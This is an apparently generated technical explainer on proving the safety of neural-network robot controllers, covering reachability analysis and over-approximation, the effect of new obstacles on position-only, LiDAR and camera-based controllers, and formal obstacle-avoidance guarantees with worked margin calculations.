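# Verifying a Learned Robot Controller When New Obstacles Appear

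## What a safety proof for a learned controller says

A learned controller is a neural network, trained from data, that chooses a robot's speed and steering. Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell where the robot will go by reading them. A safety proof is a mathematical argument that the robot, driven by one particular network and starting from any permitted position, will stay out of a stated set of dangerous situations for a stated time.

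No number of test drives can prove that a learned controller is safe. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) explain in *POLAR-Express* that a simulator samples only some of the possible starting states, so success from those states does not show what happens from the others. They instead use reachability analysis, in which a program computes everywhere the robot could go and checks whether that includes any place it must not enter. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) find in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that a substantial part of recent work on verifying learned controllers uses this approach, largely because it scales better than methods that first divide the robot's world into a finite number of cases.

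### A small robot as the example

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, trained a network to drive a Turtlebot 3 Burger, a small research robot with two separately powered wheels and a rotating laser scanner. The task was a left turn in a simulated scene surrounded by 5-metre walls. The robot can travel at up to 0.22 metres per second and turn at up to 2.84 radians (about 163 degrees) per second.

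The *state* of a robot is the group of numbers that describe its situation at one moment. The Turtlebot has three: $x$ and $y$ for its position on the floor, and $\theta$ for its heading. The *dynamics* are the equations for how the state changes under a command. A command to the Turtlebot consists of a forward speed $v$ and a turning rate $\omega$, and the equations are

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \omega.$$

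The robot moves in the direction it faces at speed $v$, while its heading changes at the rate $\omega$. If the heading is zero and the command is 0.22 m/s straight ahead, $x$ grows by 22 cm in one second and $y$ stays the same. Speed is not part of the state. In the model, the robot speeds up or brakes to any commanded speed instantly, and any proof about the model depends on that simplification.

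The network takes the three numbers of the state as input and outputs $v$ and $\omega$. It has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, with the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Including an offset for each neuron, the network has 4,546 trainable numbers, which is tiny by present standards. For training data, Yang and colleagues recorded 100 demonstration drives at 20 readings per second, using a standard navigation package to move the robot from its start to an end zone. They then adjusted the weights to minimise the squared difference between the network's commands and the demonstrated ones. The training scene had no obstacles. A separate localisation program matches the laser scans to a map of the scene, estimates the robot's position and heading, and passes only those three numbers to the network.

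### The closed loop

The controller and robot form a *closed loop*. At the start of each control period (the time between two successive decisions), the network receives the state and issues a command. The robot carries out that command, unchanged, until the period ends, and the network then computes the next command from the robot's new state. When a command includes a turn, the Turtlebot follows a circular arc of radius $v/\omega$. For example, a speed $v$ of 0.22 m/s and a turning rate $\omega$ of 0.44 radians per second give a radius of half a metre. A whole drive is a sequence of such arcs. A robot that starts two centimetres further to the left gets a slightly different first command, so it ends up somewhere slightly different and gets a different second command. Over a drive, these differences can shrink or grow.

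Examining the network alone is not enough to prove that the robot is safe. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes this narrower check as open-loop verification, which shows that no input in a permitted set leads to an output in a forbidden set. For example, it might show that the Turtlebot's network never commands full speed when the robot is facing a wall within 20 cm. A network could pass that test and still drive the robot into the wall at half speed.

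The equations also leave out some influences on a real robot, such as friction, drag and wheel slip. A model can represent these as a *disturbance*, a quantity whose value is unknown but whose limits are stated. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022), which uses a one-tenth-scale racing car, writes the dynamics as $\dot{x} = f(x, u, d)$, where $x$ is the whole state, $u$ the command and $d$ a disturbance that may take any value in a bounded set $D$. For the Turtlebot, a disturbance could represent wheel slip by letting the true speed lie anywhere between 95 and 100 per cent of the commanded speed. Yang and colleagues' model has no disturbance term, and they leave uncertainty to future work. Other methods do allow for uncertainty, such as the one in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*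 (2021), which includes noise in both the measurements and the motion.

### The form of the proof

Besides the dynamics and the network, a verifier (the program that attempts the proof) needs:

- a set $X_0$ of starting states, for instance every state within 5 cm of a mark on the floor and within 3 degrees of a given heading;
- the set $D$ of allowed disturbances, such as the 5 per cent wheel slip;
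- a *horizon* $T$, which is how far into the future the check looks, say 2 seconds;
- an *unsafe region* $U$, the set of states the robot must not enter, such as all those in which its body touches a wall.

The *reachable set* $R_{[0,T]}$ contains every state in which the closed loop can be at any moment from 0 to $T$, for any start in $X_0$ and any disturbance in $D$. With a single starting state and no disturbance it is just one curve, the path the robot will take. With a patch of starting states it widens into a tube. The theorem is then

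$$R_{[0,T]} \cap U = \varnothing,$$

or, spelled out: for every starting state in $X_0$, every disturbance that stays within $D$ and every moment up to $T$, the state of the robot lies outside $U$. Musau and colleagues use this as their definition of safety, and Yang and colleagues use the same condition without the disturbance.

The calculation can also run backward. Manganaris and colleagues describe this version, which starts from the unsafe region and finds all the states from which the robot might end up there. The robot is safe if its current state is not among them. The forward version suits a question about one known set of starting states, while the backward version maps where safety holds and where it does not.

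A proof with a 2-second horizon covers only those 2 seconds, in which the Turtlebot travels at most 44 cm. Some methods need no horizon. One of them looks for a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state. The number is negative for starting states and positive for unsafe ones, and it can never rise past zero along any path the robot takes. A robot that begins in a starting state therefore never reaches an unsafe one, however long it runs.

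Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, instead use logic to prove safety for unlimited time. Their simplest example is a vehicle on a straight line that can stop instantly. It may move, at any speed up to $V$, only if the remaining distance is at least $V$ times the control period. Otherwise it must stop. The vehicle can't travel farther than that in one period, so the remaining distance can't fall below zero during that period, and the same argument applies to every later period. At the Turtlebot's top speed, with a period of 0.2 seconds, the rule would require a remaining distance of at least 4.4 cm. They call this a toy example, and proofs for curved motion with acceleration take far more work.

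Safety in this sense does not require the robot to complete its task. Bohrer and colleagues remark that a motionless robot is technically safe, and a safety proof for the Turtlebot would not show that it ever completes its left turn.

### Why the computed set is larger than the true one

Wang and colleagues note that computing the exact reachable set is undecidable for general nonlinear dynamics, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every such system. Verifiers therefore compute an *over-approximation* $\hat{R}$, a set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and is usually larger.

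The crudest over-approximation for the Turtlebot requires no analysis of the network. The robot cannot exceed 0.22 m/s, so after 2 seconds it must be inside a disc of radius 44 cm around its starting point. If every position in that disc is safe, the robot is safe whatever the network does. But if the robot is driving forward with a wall 30 cm behind it, the check fails because the disc overlaps the wall, even though the robot is moving away from it.

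That is a false alarm, which is always a risk with over-approximation. But over-approximation cannot miss a collision that is possible in the model. If some permitted start and some permitted disturbance lead to a collision within the horizon, the colliding state belongs to $R$ by definition. Since $\hat{R}$ contains $R$, it overlaps the unsafe region and the check fails. An empty overlap therefore proves safety, while a nonempty one may mean either that the danger is real or only that the computed set is too big.

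Practical verifiers do better than the disc by following the closed loop one control period at a time. From a set of starting states, the verifier computes a set that contains every command the network could give, then a set that contains every motion those commands could cause before the next decision. The possible states at the end of that period become the starting set for the next one. Suppose the Turtlebot starts somewhere in a square with 2 cm sides, with a heading between −0.05 and 0.05 radians, and the network could command a speed of 0.20 to 0.22 m/s and a left turn of 0.3 to 0.4 radians per second. After 0.2 seconds, simple interval arithmetic gives a box about 2.4 cm long and 2.8 cm wide, with a heading between 0.01 and 0.13 radians.

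Some of this growth is real, since a faster robot gets further, but the rest comes from the way the box is calculated. To find the box's rightmost edge, the calculation combines the top speed with a heading of −0.05 radians for the whole 0.2 seconds, even though every possible command turns the robot left during that time. The excess carries into each later round as if it were real, so the boxes keep growing. POLAR-Express, the program by Wang and colleagues, limits this by carrying along a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval, which preserves much of the connection between where the robot started and where it is now.

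One benchmark shows how much this matters. A learned controller had to keep a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) within set limits of a moving reference point for 30 control steps. POLAR-Express proved it safe in 13.1 seconds. A simpler combination of two existing tools ran for three hours on the same task and ended with "unknown", even though the controller was just as safe.

The guarantee against missed dangers depends on the software being correct. When Wang and colleagues ran another well-known tool, CORA, on a benchmark with 12 state variables, the sets it computed did not cover the simulated paths, so they were not over-approximations. The guarantee also depends on how well the model matches the real robot. Musau and colleagues warn that the predictions may be invalid if the model represents the real vehicle poorly, and Bohrer and colleagues note that any model of a robot's motion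 is an approximation. If the wheels slip by 10 per cent and the proof allowed for only 5, the true path can leave the computed set even if the mathematics is correct.

### Before deployment and during operation

Engineers can attempt such a proof before the robot moves, when they have time for a slow computation (POLAR-Express took nearly nine minutes on the 12-variable benchmark). They can use a large starting set and a long horizon, and if the proof fails, they still have time to retrain the network or tighten the computation. However, *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports that all existing verifiers can handle only relatively small networks, far below the size of a modern foundation model (a large general-purpose network). Manganaris and colleagues add that methods which propagate sets in this way have succeeded mostly in small simulated settings with accurate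 models.

*Runtime verification* here means repeating the safety check during operation with the latest sensor data. The formula stays the same, but the starting set shrinks to the robot's current state plus any localisation error, and the horizon shrinks to the next moments of driving. There is also less time to compute the answer, which is useful only if it arrives before the next control decision. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) puts this limit at typically 10 to 100 milliseconds.

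Bohrer and colleagues say that only verification in advance, not during operation, can show safety in all of infinitely many states. That is fair for a program that checks one state at a time. But a reachability check at runtime covers a whole set of states, though only a small one around the robot's current position.

The smaller coverage is worth accepting because nobody can list every situation in advance. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) makes this argument for road traffic, where every situation is unique and classical verification before deployment can investigate only a certain class of them. A proof made before the robot sets off takes the unsafe region from an existing map or description, but a runtime check can use what the sensors have just detected. Yang and colleagues do this, running a new check every 0.2 seconds as the Turtlebot drives.

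## Why a proof for the training scene does not cover a new obstacle

Suppose an engineer has proved that the Turtlebot will not touch a wall for 2 seconds after leaving a marked patch of floor, and someone then leaves a cardboard box on its route. The theorem $R_{[0,T]} \cap U = \varnothing$ is still true, but it does not cover the room with the box. Its unsafe region $U$ contains only states in which the robot touches a wall, and its reachable set $R_{[0,T]}$ comes from a model of the room without the box.

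The box can make a difference in three places:

- *The unsafe region.* The states in which the robot touches the box are now unsafe too.
- *The network's input.* If the network receives sensor readings, the box changes them, and different readings can lead to different commands.
- *The position estimate.* If the robot works out where it is by comparing sensor readings with a map, a box that is missing from the map can throw the estimate off.

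A new obstacle always changes the unsafe region. It may also change the network's input and the position estimate, depending on how the robot uses its sensors, so a controller that receives only a position needs different treatment from one that receives sensor data.

### A controller that receives only its position

Yang and colleagues put obstacles of random size and location in the path of their Turtlebot after training. The network's inputs are still just $x$, $y$ and $\theta$, so at any given position and heading it issues the same command whether or not there is a box ahead. The robot drives as it did in the empty room, right up to the moment it hits something, and its reachable set stays the same. If $O$ is the set of states in which the robot touches the box, then

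$$R \cap (U \cup O) = (R \cap U) \cup (R \cap O) = R \cap O,$$

because the old proof already showed that $R \cap U$ is empty. The only new work is to test the old reachable set, or the saved over-approximation of it, against the box.

For example, suppose the robot starts with its centre somewhere in a square with 2 cm sides, and its heading is within 0.05 radians of straight ahead. The network drives it in a straight line at 0.20 to 0.22 m/s. After 2 seconds, its centre can be at most 45 cm ahead of the middle of the square and 3.2 cm to either side. The robot's body is modelled as a disc with a 10 cm radius, and a box is placed in its path with the near face 50 cm ahead. The robot touches the box once its centre is 40 cm ahead, so the old set overlaps the new unsafe region and the check fails. The failure is correct because a robot that starts at the front of the square and drives at top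 speed hits the box after about 1.8 seconds.

If the box is 10 cm further away, the old set stops 5 cm short of the unsafe region, so the 2-second guarantee holds in the new scene without a new analysis of the network. However, the fastest robot would hit the box about 0.2 seconds after the guarantee ends. The guarantee also holds for a box whose near side is 30 cm to the left of the path.

Other forms of proof carry over less directly. A backward calculation starts from the unsafe region, so the verifier has to run it again from the new obstacle. A barrier function still works if it is positive at every state in which the robot touches the new obstacle. Otherwise, someone has to look for a new function.

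A position-only controller cannot steer around a new box. The check can show that the network is about to drive the robot into the box, but another part of the robot has to avoid it.

### An obstacle that is missing from the map

All of this assumes that the robot's position estimate is right. The Turtlebot estimates its position using adaptive Monte Carlo localisation, which relies on a map of the room, and the new box is not on that map.

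Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011), in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*, explain how this can go wrong in a related method. The robot keeps a probability $Bel(l)$ for every position $l$ it might be in. When a sensor reading $s$ arrives, it updates each of them:

$$Bel(l) \leftarrow \alpha \, P(s \mid l) \, Bel(l).$$

Here $P(s \mid l)$ is how likely that reading would be at position $l$ according to the map, and $\alpha$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the map shows a wall 3 metres ahead of the robot, but a box stands 2 metres ahead. A reading of 2 metres is unlikely at the robot's true position and likely one metre further forward, so some of the probability moves there. Readings in other directions still fit the true position, which should limit the error from a single box. Crowds are a bigger problem, and Fox and colleagues say that earlier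 versions of the method, which assume that nothing in the scene changes, typically fail when people block the sensors for long periods.

Their remedy is to update the probabilities only with readings that very probably came from an object on the map. They used it on Rhino and Minerva, two robots that gave museum tours in Bonn and Washington. This filter also discards the readings that reveal the new box, so the obstacle-detection program has to receive the unfiltered scan.

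If the position estimate is 5 cm off, the network issues the command for a place 5 cm from the robot's true position. The old reachable set still applies if the original proof considered every command the network might give for any estimate within 5 cm of the true position, and if the box does not push the error beyond 5 cm. Yang and colleagues start each calculation from the estimated state alone, so their reachable sets include no margin for localisation error.

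### A controller that receives sensor readings

Many learned controllers receive sensor data directly. One common sensor is a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface in many directions. Each measurement is called a *ray*. If a network receives these rays, testing the old reachable set against the new obstacle can give the wrong answer.

Take a robot that drives at 0.2 m/s along the middle of a corridor 2 metres wide. It has just two rays, one pointing left and one pointing right, with readings $d_L$ and $d_R$ in metres. In place of a network it has a simple rule for the turning rate,

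$$\omega = 0.5\,(d_L - d_R),$$

where a positive $\omega$ means a left turn. In the empty corridor both readings are 1 metre and the robot goes straight. If it starts exactly in the middle and faces straight ahead, its reachable set is a line down the centre of the corridor.

Now suppose someone puts a long crate against the right-hand wall, with its side 40 cm from the centre line, and a thin post 38 cm ahead of the robot and 18 cm to the left of the line. A robot with a radius of 10 cm that follows the old line clears the crate by 30 cm and the post by 8 cm. The old reachable set does not overlap the new unsafe region, so the check passes.

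But the robot no longer follows that line. The right-hand ray now measures 0.4 metres, so the first command is a left turn of 0.3 radians per second. The turn becomes gentler as the robot moves away from the crate, but without the post the robot would be about 11 cm left of the line after 2 seconds. It hits the post after about 1.8 seconds. Both rays point sideways, so neither detects the post before the collision.

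In symbols, the closed loop is

$$\dot{x} = f\big(x,\ \kappa(h_W(x)),\ d\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the controller, $W$ is the collection of surfaces in the scene and $h_W(x)$ is what the controller receives in state $x$ when those surfaces are present. For a controller that receives only its exact position, $h_W(x)$ is just $x$, whatever is in the room. For a LiDAR controller, a new box changes $W$, which changes the readings, the commands and the path. The verifier has to compute a new reachable set, using a sensor model that includes the box, before it tests anything against the new unsafe region.

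Unlike a position-only network, one that receives the rays might learn to steer around obstacles, but proving anything about it is much harder.

### A proof with laser rays and polygonal obstacles

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) presents a proof that includes both the LiDAR and the obstacles. The robot moves on a flat floor among obstacles with straight edges, and the network receives rays evenly spaced all around the robot.

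A ray's reading is a simple function of the robot's position as long as the ray keeps hitting the same edge. If a ray points along the $x$ axis at a wall at $x = 3$, its reading is $3 - x$. If a box with its near face at $x = 2$ is then placed in front of part of that wall, the reading becomes $2 - x$ where the box blocks the ray and remains $3 - x$ elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues therefore divide the floor into regions in which each ray hits the same edge wherever the robot stands. To find the boundaries, their algorithm draws a line from every corner of every obstacle, backward along every ray direction, until the line meets another surface. Inside each region, the readings are affine functions of the robot's position (a fixed matrix times the position, plus a fixed vector). A solver can combine these functions with the robot's motion equations and the network to work out whether the robot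 could get from one region to another in a single step.

In the last stage, the algorithm marks every region that contains part of an obstacle as unsafe. It then marks every region from which the robot could move into a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no more regions to mark. A robot that starts in an unmarked region avoids the obstacles at every later step, however long it runs.

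A new box adds corners, which changes the regions. With 38 rays, increasing the number of corners from 8 to 12, as adding a rectangular box would, raised the number of regions from 1,851 to 2,418. Dividing the floor again took about half a second. Analyzing the network takes much longer. For a network with 182 neurons in two hidden layers, the preparatory calculation for a single region took almost three and a half hours. The earlier results stay valid for regions from which no ray can hit the box, but the solver has to repeat the work for the others.

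The method also relies on the strong assumptions that the motion equations are linear, the readings are exact, and the scanner always faces the same way, as it would on a drone that holds its heading. The method does not apply to the Turtlebot because its scanner turns with the robot.

### The racing car: proof and real hallway

In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) allowed the scanner to turn and then compared the proof with a real vehicle. They used the same type of racing car that Musau and colleagues used later. The car drives through hallways with right-angle turns at a constant throttle, reaching a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. Ten times a second, the network receives LiDAR readings and outputs a steering angle of up to 15 degrees left or right.

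The sensor model contains only walls. For each ray, it determines which of up to four walls the ray hits, then divides the car's distance from that wall by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the perpendicular to the wall. If the wall is 1 metre away and the angle is 60 degrees, the reading is 2 metres.

This formula causes two problems for the verifier. When a ray is nearly parallel to a wall, a small uncertainty about the car's heading causes a large uncertainty in the reading, which is 3.86 metres at 75 degrees and 4.13 metres at 76. When the car's position is slightly uncertain, a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls, so the verifier has to follow both possibilities separately. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

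The verification tool Verisig had to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm band in the middle of the hallway could drive for 7 seconds, around a turn and into the next hallway, without coming within 0.3 metres of a wall. It proved this for 7 of the 12 networks that used 21 rays. This required cutting the starting band into pieces 0.2 to 0.5 cm wide, and each piece took 1 to 2.5 hours to verify on average. With 41 rays, Verisig nearly succeeded for one network, but 2 of the 100 pieces were still unfinished after 24 hours. It failed with 61 rays, which is far fewer than the 1,081 in the car's full scan.

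The network took only about a tenth of the computing time, and the car and sensor model took the rest. A box in the hallway would add to that larger share, because each visible side is another surface that a ray might hit and another case for the verifier to follow.

Ivanov and colleagues then ran the 21-ray networks on the real car, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Some surfaces in the hallway were reflective, and when one reflects a ray away, the LiDAR registers open space in that direction. Each network drove ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. The table shows how many runs ended without the car hitting a wall. DDPG and TD3 are the two training algorithms, and the number after each is the number of neurons per layer.

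| Networks | Result of the proof attempt | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64, first | proved | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG 64, second | proved | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG 64, third | ran out of time | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG 128, all three | ran out of time | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3 64, all three | proved | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3 128, first and second | proved | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
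| TD3 128, third | tool crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The first network in the table had a valid proof, but the robot it controlled hit a wall in all ten runs with the reflective surfaces uncovered. The model had the walls in the right places, but reflections made the readings longer than it predicted. A new obstacle, such as a box, also causes a mismatch with the model, in this case by making the readings too short.

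In the table, with the surfaces covered, the networks with a proof were safe in 64 of 70 runs and those without one in 45 of 50, which is practically the same rate. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the real hallway resembles the model, but these results only suggest that the sensor model was fairly accurate when there were few reflections. The results don't show that networks with a proof were safer, or that a failed proof attempt was evidence of danger.

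When the team removed five rays at random near the turn in simulation, similar crashes occurred, and the first network was safe in only 24 per cent of runs. The team could not train a network that performed well with these rays missing.

Adding noise to the sensor model helps only if the noise resembles the real errors. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) models the same kind of car with uniform random noise on each of 21 rays. That suits small measurement errors, but *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) shows real scans in which reflected rays look like gaps in the wall. A box instead shortens several neighbouring rays at once, for as long as it is in range. Noise wide enough to include both effects would allow almost any reading, so the reachable set would become too large to prove much.

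### Replacing the camera with a learned model

A camera is harder to include in a proof because there is no simple formula for the image it will produce at a given position. A recent approach is to train a second neural network to generate that image from the robot's state. The two networks together form one larger network that takes in a state and outputs a command, so a verifier can treat it like a position-only controller.

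*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator that produces exactly one image for each state. Its training penalises errors in the pixels that most affect the controller, and differences between the commands that the real and generated images lead to. In one test, a simulated car had to brake behind a stopped vehicle. On a scale from 0 to 1, the brake command differed by an average of 0.025 between generated and original images, compared with 0.123 for an older type of generator that also takes random numbers as input. Over a whole braking run, the car's state with generated images differed from its state with camera images by an average of 4.45 per cent of the normal range.

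One image per state leaves out things like changes in lighting. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds a few inputs that represent such physical conditions, each with a stated range, and the verifier has to consider every combination. The paper also studies emergency braking, where the state consists of the car's speed and its distance from a stationary obstacle. It divides the possible starting states into 10,000 cells. With colour images, the procedure proved 4,677 cells safe, found a failure in 3,498 and left the other 1,825 undecided after 550 hours on a graphics processor.

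These are proofs about a car that receives generated images. To extend them to the real camera $P$, someone would have to show that the generator $\hat{P}$ always leads the controller $C$ to nearly the same command:

$$\lVert C(P(s)) - C(\hat{P}(s)) \rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The verifier could then treat $\varepsilon$ as a disturbance in the command, and the proof would cover the real camera too. Neither group has such a bound. Geng and colleagues report only average errors, and the error in a particular state could be much larger. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee linking their generator to the camera it replaces, and they trained and tested it only on simulated images.

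A new obstacle widens the gap. In the braking example, the generator's inputs describe the distance to one obstacle, the car's speed and conditions such as lighting. No input describes a second object, such as a bicycle at the side of the road. If the training images contained no bicycle, the generator can't have learned to draw one, and varying the lighting won't produce one. The real camera image contains the bicycle, and the controller may respond by braking later than the proof assumed. Geng and colleagues also deliberately give up accuracy in the background that the controller ignored in the training images, where a new object could appear.

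Retraining the generator with images of the bicycle could be quick, since Akinwande and colleagues trained theirs in under a minute. But the generator would also need inputs for the bicycle's position, and the verifier would have to run for hundreds of hours again.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, avoid learned generators because these may not produce every image the camera could record. Instead, they cut a picture of the scene into separate objects and specify how each object moves in the image when the robot's state changes. In their example of a jointed arm, if the angle of the upper link is known to be between 45 and 50 degrees, the picture of that link can only be rotated by an amount in that range. They use such ranges to calculate lower and upper limits on each pixel's brightness, then carry those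 limits through the controller and the motion equations. The result is a true over-approximation if the picture and the movements are right.

The method has been tested on three simple simulated tasks. Each scene needs to be prepared only once, and any controller can then use that preparation. But a new obstacle creates a new scene, so someone has to add a picture of the object and a rule for how it moves in the image. A proof can cover a box that isn't in the scene yet only if the engineer has already described the box and the range of places where it might be.

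## What a verifier must assume about new obstacles

An engineer who wants a proof to cover future obstacles must limit which obstacles can appear and where, because no controller could avoid them all. Suppose the Turtlebot is driving at its top speed of 0.22 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². (The braking figure is only an illustration, because Yang and colleagues' model lets the robot stop instantly.) It then needs 0.22 seconds and 2.4 cm to stop. If a wide panel falls to the floor 2 cm in front of the robot, the robot hits it even if it brakes at once. Turning as sharply as it can while braking doesn't help, because the robot still moves 2.3 cm forward and the panel extends too far to both sides. Roboticists call this situation an inevitable collision state.

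The robot also takes time to start braking. If it makes a decision every 0.2 seconds, it may travel 4.4 cm before it reacts, so its *stopping distance*, measured from the moment it detects the obstacle, is up to 6.8 cm. A faster computer could shorten the reaction distance, but no software can reduce the 2.4 cm the robot travels while braking.

The statement "this robot never hits any obstacle" is therefore false for every robot that moves, whatever controls it, and no sound verifier can prove it. To rule out the falling panel, a proof must assume that obstacles don't appear so close to the robot, or that the sensors detect them from further away. Otherwise, it must guarantee something weaker than the absence of collisions. A weaker guarantee is hard to avoid with moving obstacles, since a person can walk into a robot that is standing still.

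### Four guarantees and what each one assumes

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved four guarantees for a wheeled robot that drives forward along circular arcs and straight lines.

| Guarantee | What the robot ensures | What must be true of the obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle | They never move |
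| Passive safety | It is standing still if any collision happens | They never move faster than a known speed |
| Passive friendly safety | The same, and it leaves obstacles enough room to stop | They also have a known minimum braking rate and a known maximum reaction time |
| Passive orientation safety | Passive safety towards obstacles within its field of view | They obey the speed limit, and those outside its view keep out of its way |

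These theorems are about a rule for choosing the robot's commands, and they contain no map or list of obstacles. The rule is based on the dynamic window method, a standard way of avoiding obstacles in which the robot considers only speeds and curves that still let it stop in time. The robot may always brake as hard as it can, and once stopped it may stay where it is. It may accelerate along a new curve only if its distance from the nearest obstacle exceeds a certain margin. The proof holds wherever that obstacle is, so it already covers a box that arrives years later, provided the box behaves as assumed.

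The theorems do not establish which commands a neural network will choose, so their guarantees cover a learned controller only if another program checks its commands against the rule.

### The margin for obstacles that stand still

The margin for static safety depends on the robot's speed $v$, the braking rate $b$ that it can always achieve, its maximum acceleration $A$, and its reaction time $\varepsilon$. The reaction time is the longest possible time before the next decision takes effect, including delays in the sensors, the computer and the motors.

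From speed $v$, the robot needs $v/b$ seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is $v/2$, so it travels $v^2/(2b)$. But in the worst case it has just decided to accelerate, and the next decision is $\varepsilon$ seconds away. In that time it travels $\varepsilon v + A\varepsilon^2/2$ and reaches the speed $v + A\varepsilon$, from which it then has to brake. The total is

$$\varepsilon v + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \frac{(v + A\varepsilon)^2}{2b} = \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(1 + \frac{A}{b}\right)\left(\varepsilon v + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}\right).$$

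The right-hand side is the margin that Mitsch and colleagues use. With $v = 0.22$ m/s, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ s and $A = b = 1$ m/s², the first term is 0.024 m and the second is $2 \times 0.064 = 0.128$ m, for a total of about 0.15 m. The formula treats the robot as a point, so a Turtlebot with a 10 cm radius must keep its centre about 25 cm from the box.

The proof that the rule is safe for unlimited time shows that the distance to any obstacle always stays greater than $v^2/(2b)$, which means the robot can still stop. If the margin test passes, this remains true until the next decision, even if the robot accelerates the whole time. If the test fails, the robot brakes, and its stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as the distance to the obstacle. A robot that starts from a standstill, not touching anything, therefore never touches anything. The argument also works on curves, because a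 robot that drives 15 cm along an arc ends up no more than 15 cm from where it started.

The margin is larger than the Turtlebot needs, because the robot can't go faster than 0.22 m/s. A refined version of the rule, also proved, replaces $A$ with the acceleration the robot has chosen. At constant speed that acceleration is zero, and the margin falls from 15 cm to the stopping distance of 6.8 cm.

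A further refinement accounts for the robot's path. In an example from the paper, a robot drives at 4 m/s around a circle with a circumference of 2 metres and reacts within one second. The basic rule requires at least 4 metres of free space, although the robot never gets more than 64 cm from where it started. The refined rule uses the obstacle's distance from the circle. If the obstacle stands still and isn't on the circle, the robot may keep driving.

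Even a cardboard box is a moving obstacle while someone is putting it down in front of the robot. The static safety guarantee covers the box only if it comes to rest outside the distance that the robot needs at that moment.

### Obstacles that move

For passive safety, the obstacle may move in any direction at any speed up to $V$. It may turn around or go from standing still to full speed in an instant, and it may do so between two of the robot's decisions. The robot takes up to $\varepsilon + (v + A\varepsilon)/b$ seconds to stop, and in the worst case the obstacle comes straight at it for all of that time. The margin therefore grows by

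$$V\left(\varepsilon + \frac{v + A\varepsilon}{b}\right) = V\left(\frac{v}{b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\varepsilon\right).$$

With the same numbers as before, the robot stops within 0.62 seconds. A person walking at 1 m/s covers 0.62 m in that time, so the margin rises from 0.15 m to 0.77 m. The person's movement accounts for four fifths of the new margin. For a Turtlebot that holds its speed, the refined rule gives 0.49 m.

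The faster a verifier assumes obstacles can move, the slower the robot must drive. Mitsch and colleagues calculate the effect for a robot with $A = b = 1$ m/s² and a reaction time of 0.05 seconds. In a doorway, where the nearest obstacle is 25 cm away, the robot can drive at up to 0.61 m/s if nothing else moves, but only 0.12 m/s if obstacles may move at 1 m/s. In a corridor with 1.25 metres of clearance, the same change lowers its top speed from 1.48 to 0.77 m/s. Some combinations of fast obstacles and slow reactions reduce the permitted speed in the doorway to zero.

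The robot can lose less speed if each obstacle has its own assumed maximum speed, with $V = 0$ for furniture and $V = 1$ m/s for people. The paper proves this version too, for any number of obstacles. The robot can then pass close to a cupboard and still keep its distance from a pedestrian. However, the proof now depends on the program that distinguishes people from furniture. If that program labels a person standing still as furniture, the robot may come within 15 cm of them just as they are about to step forward.

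Passive safety allows the robot to stop in places where it is bound to be hit. For example, it could halt just around a corner, in front of a forklift truck that has no time to brake. Passive friendly safety rules this out by adding the distance that the obstacle needs to stop. If the obstacle reacts within $\tau$ seconds and can brake at a rate of at least $b_o$, that distance is

$$\tau V + \frac{V^2}{2b_o}.$$

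For $V = 1$ m/s, $\tau = 0.5$ s and $b_o = 1$ m/s², it comes to 1 metre, and the Turtlebot's margin rises to 1.77 m. The proof must show that the robot stops in time whatever it and the obstacle do, and that the obstacle then has at least one way to stop without touching the robot. If the obstacle has enough room to stop but drives on and hits the robot, the obstacle is to blame and the guarantee doesn't cover the collision.

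### A limited field of view

The first three guarantees assume that the robot can detect obstacles all around it. Passive orientation safety is for a robot that sees only a sector of angle $\gamma$ in front of it. On a curve of radius $r$, the robot leaves that sector after turning through the angle $\gamma$, a distance of $\gamma |r|$. An obstacle might be standing just beyond that point and come into view too late for the robot to brake. The robot must therefore be able to stop before it gets there, so $\gamma |r|$ must be greater than the margin for stationary obstacles.

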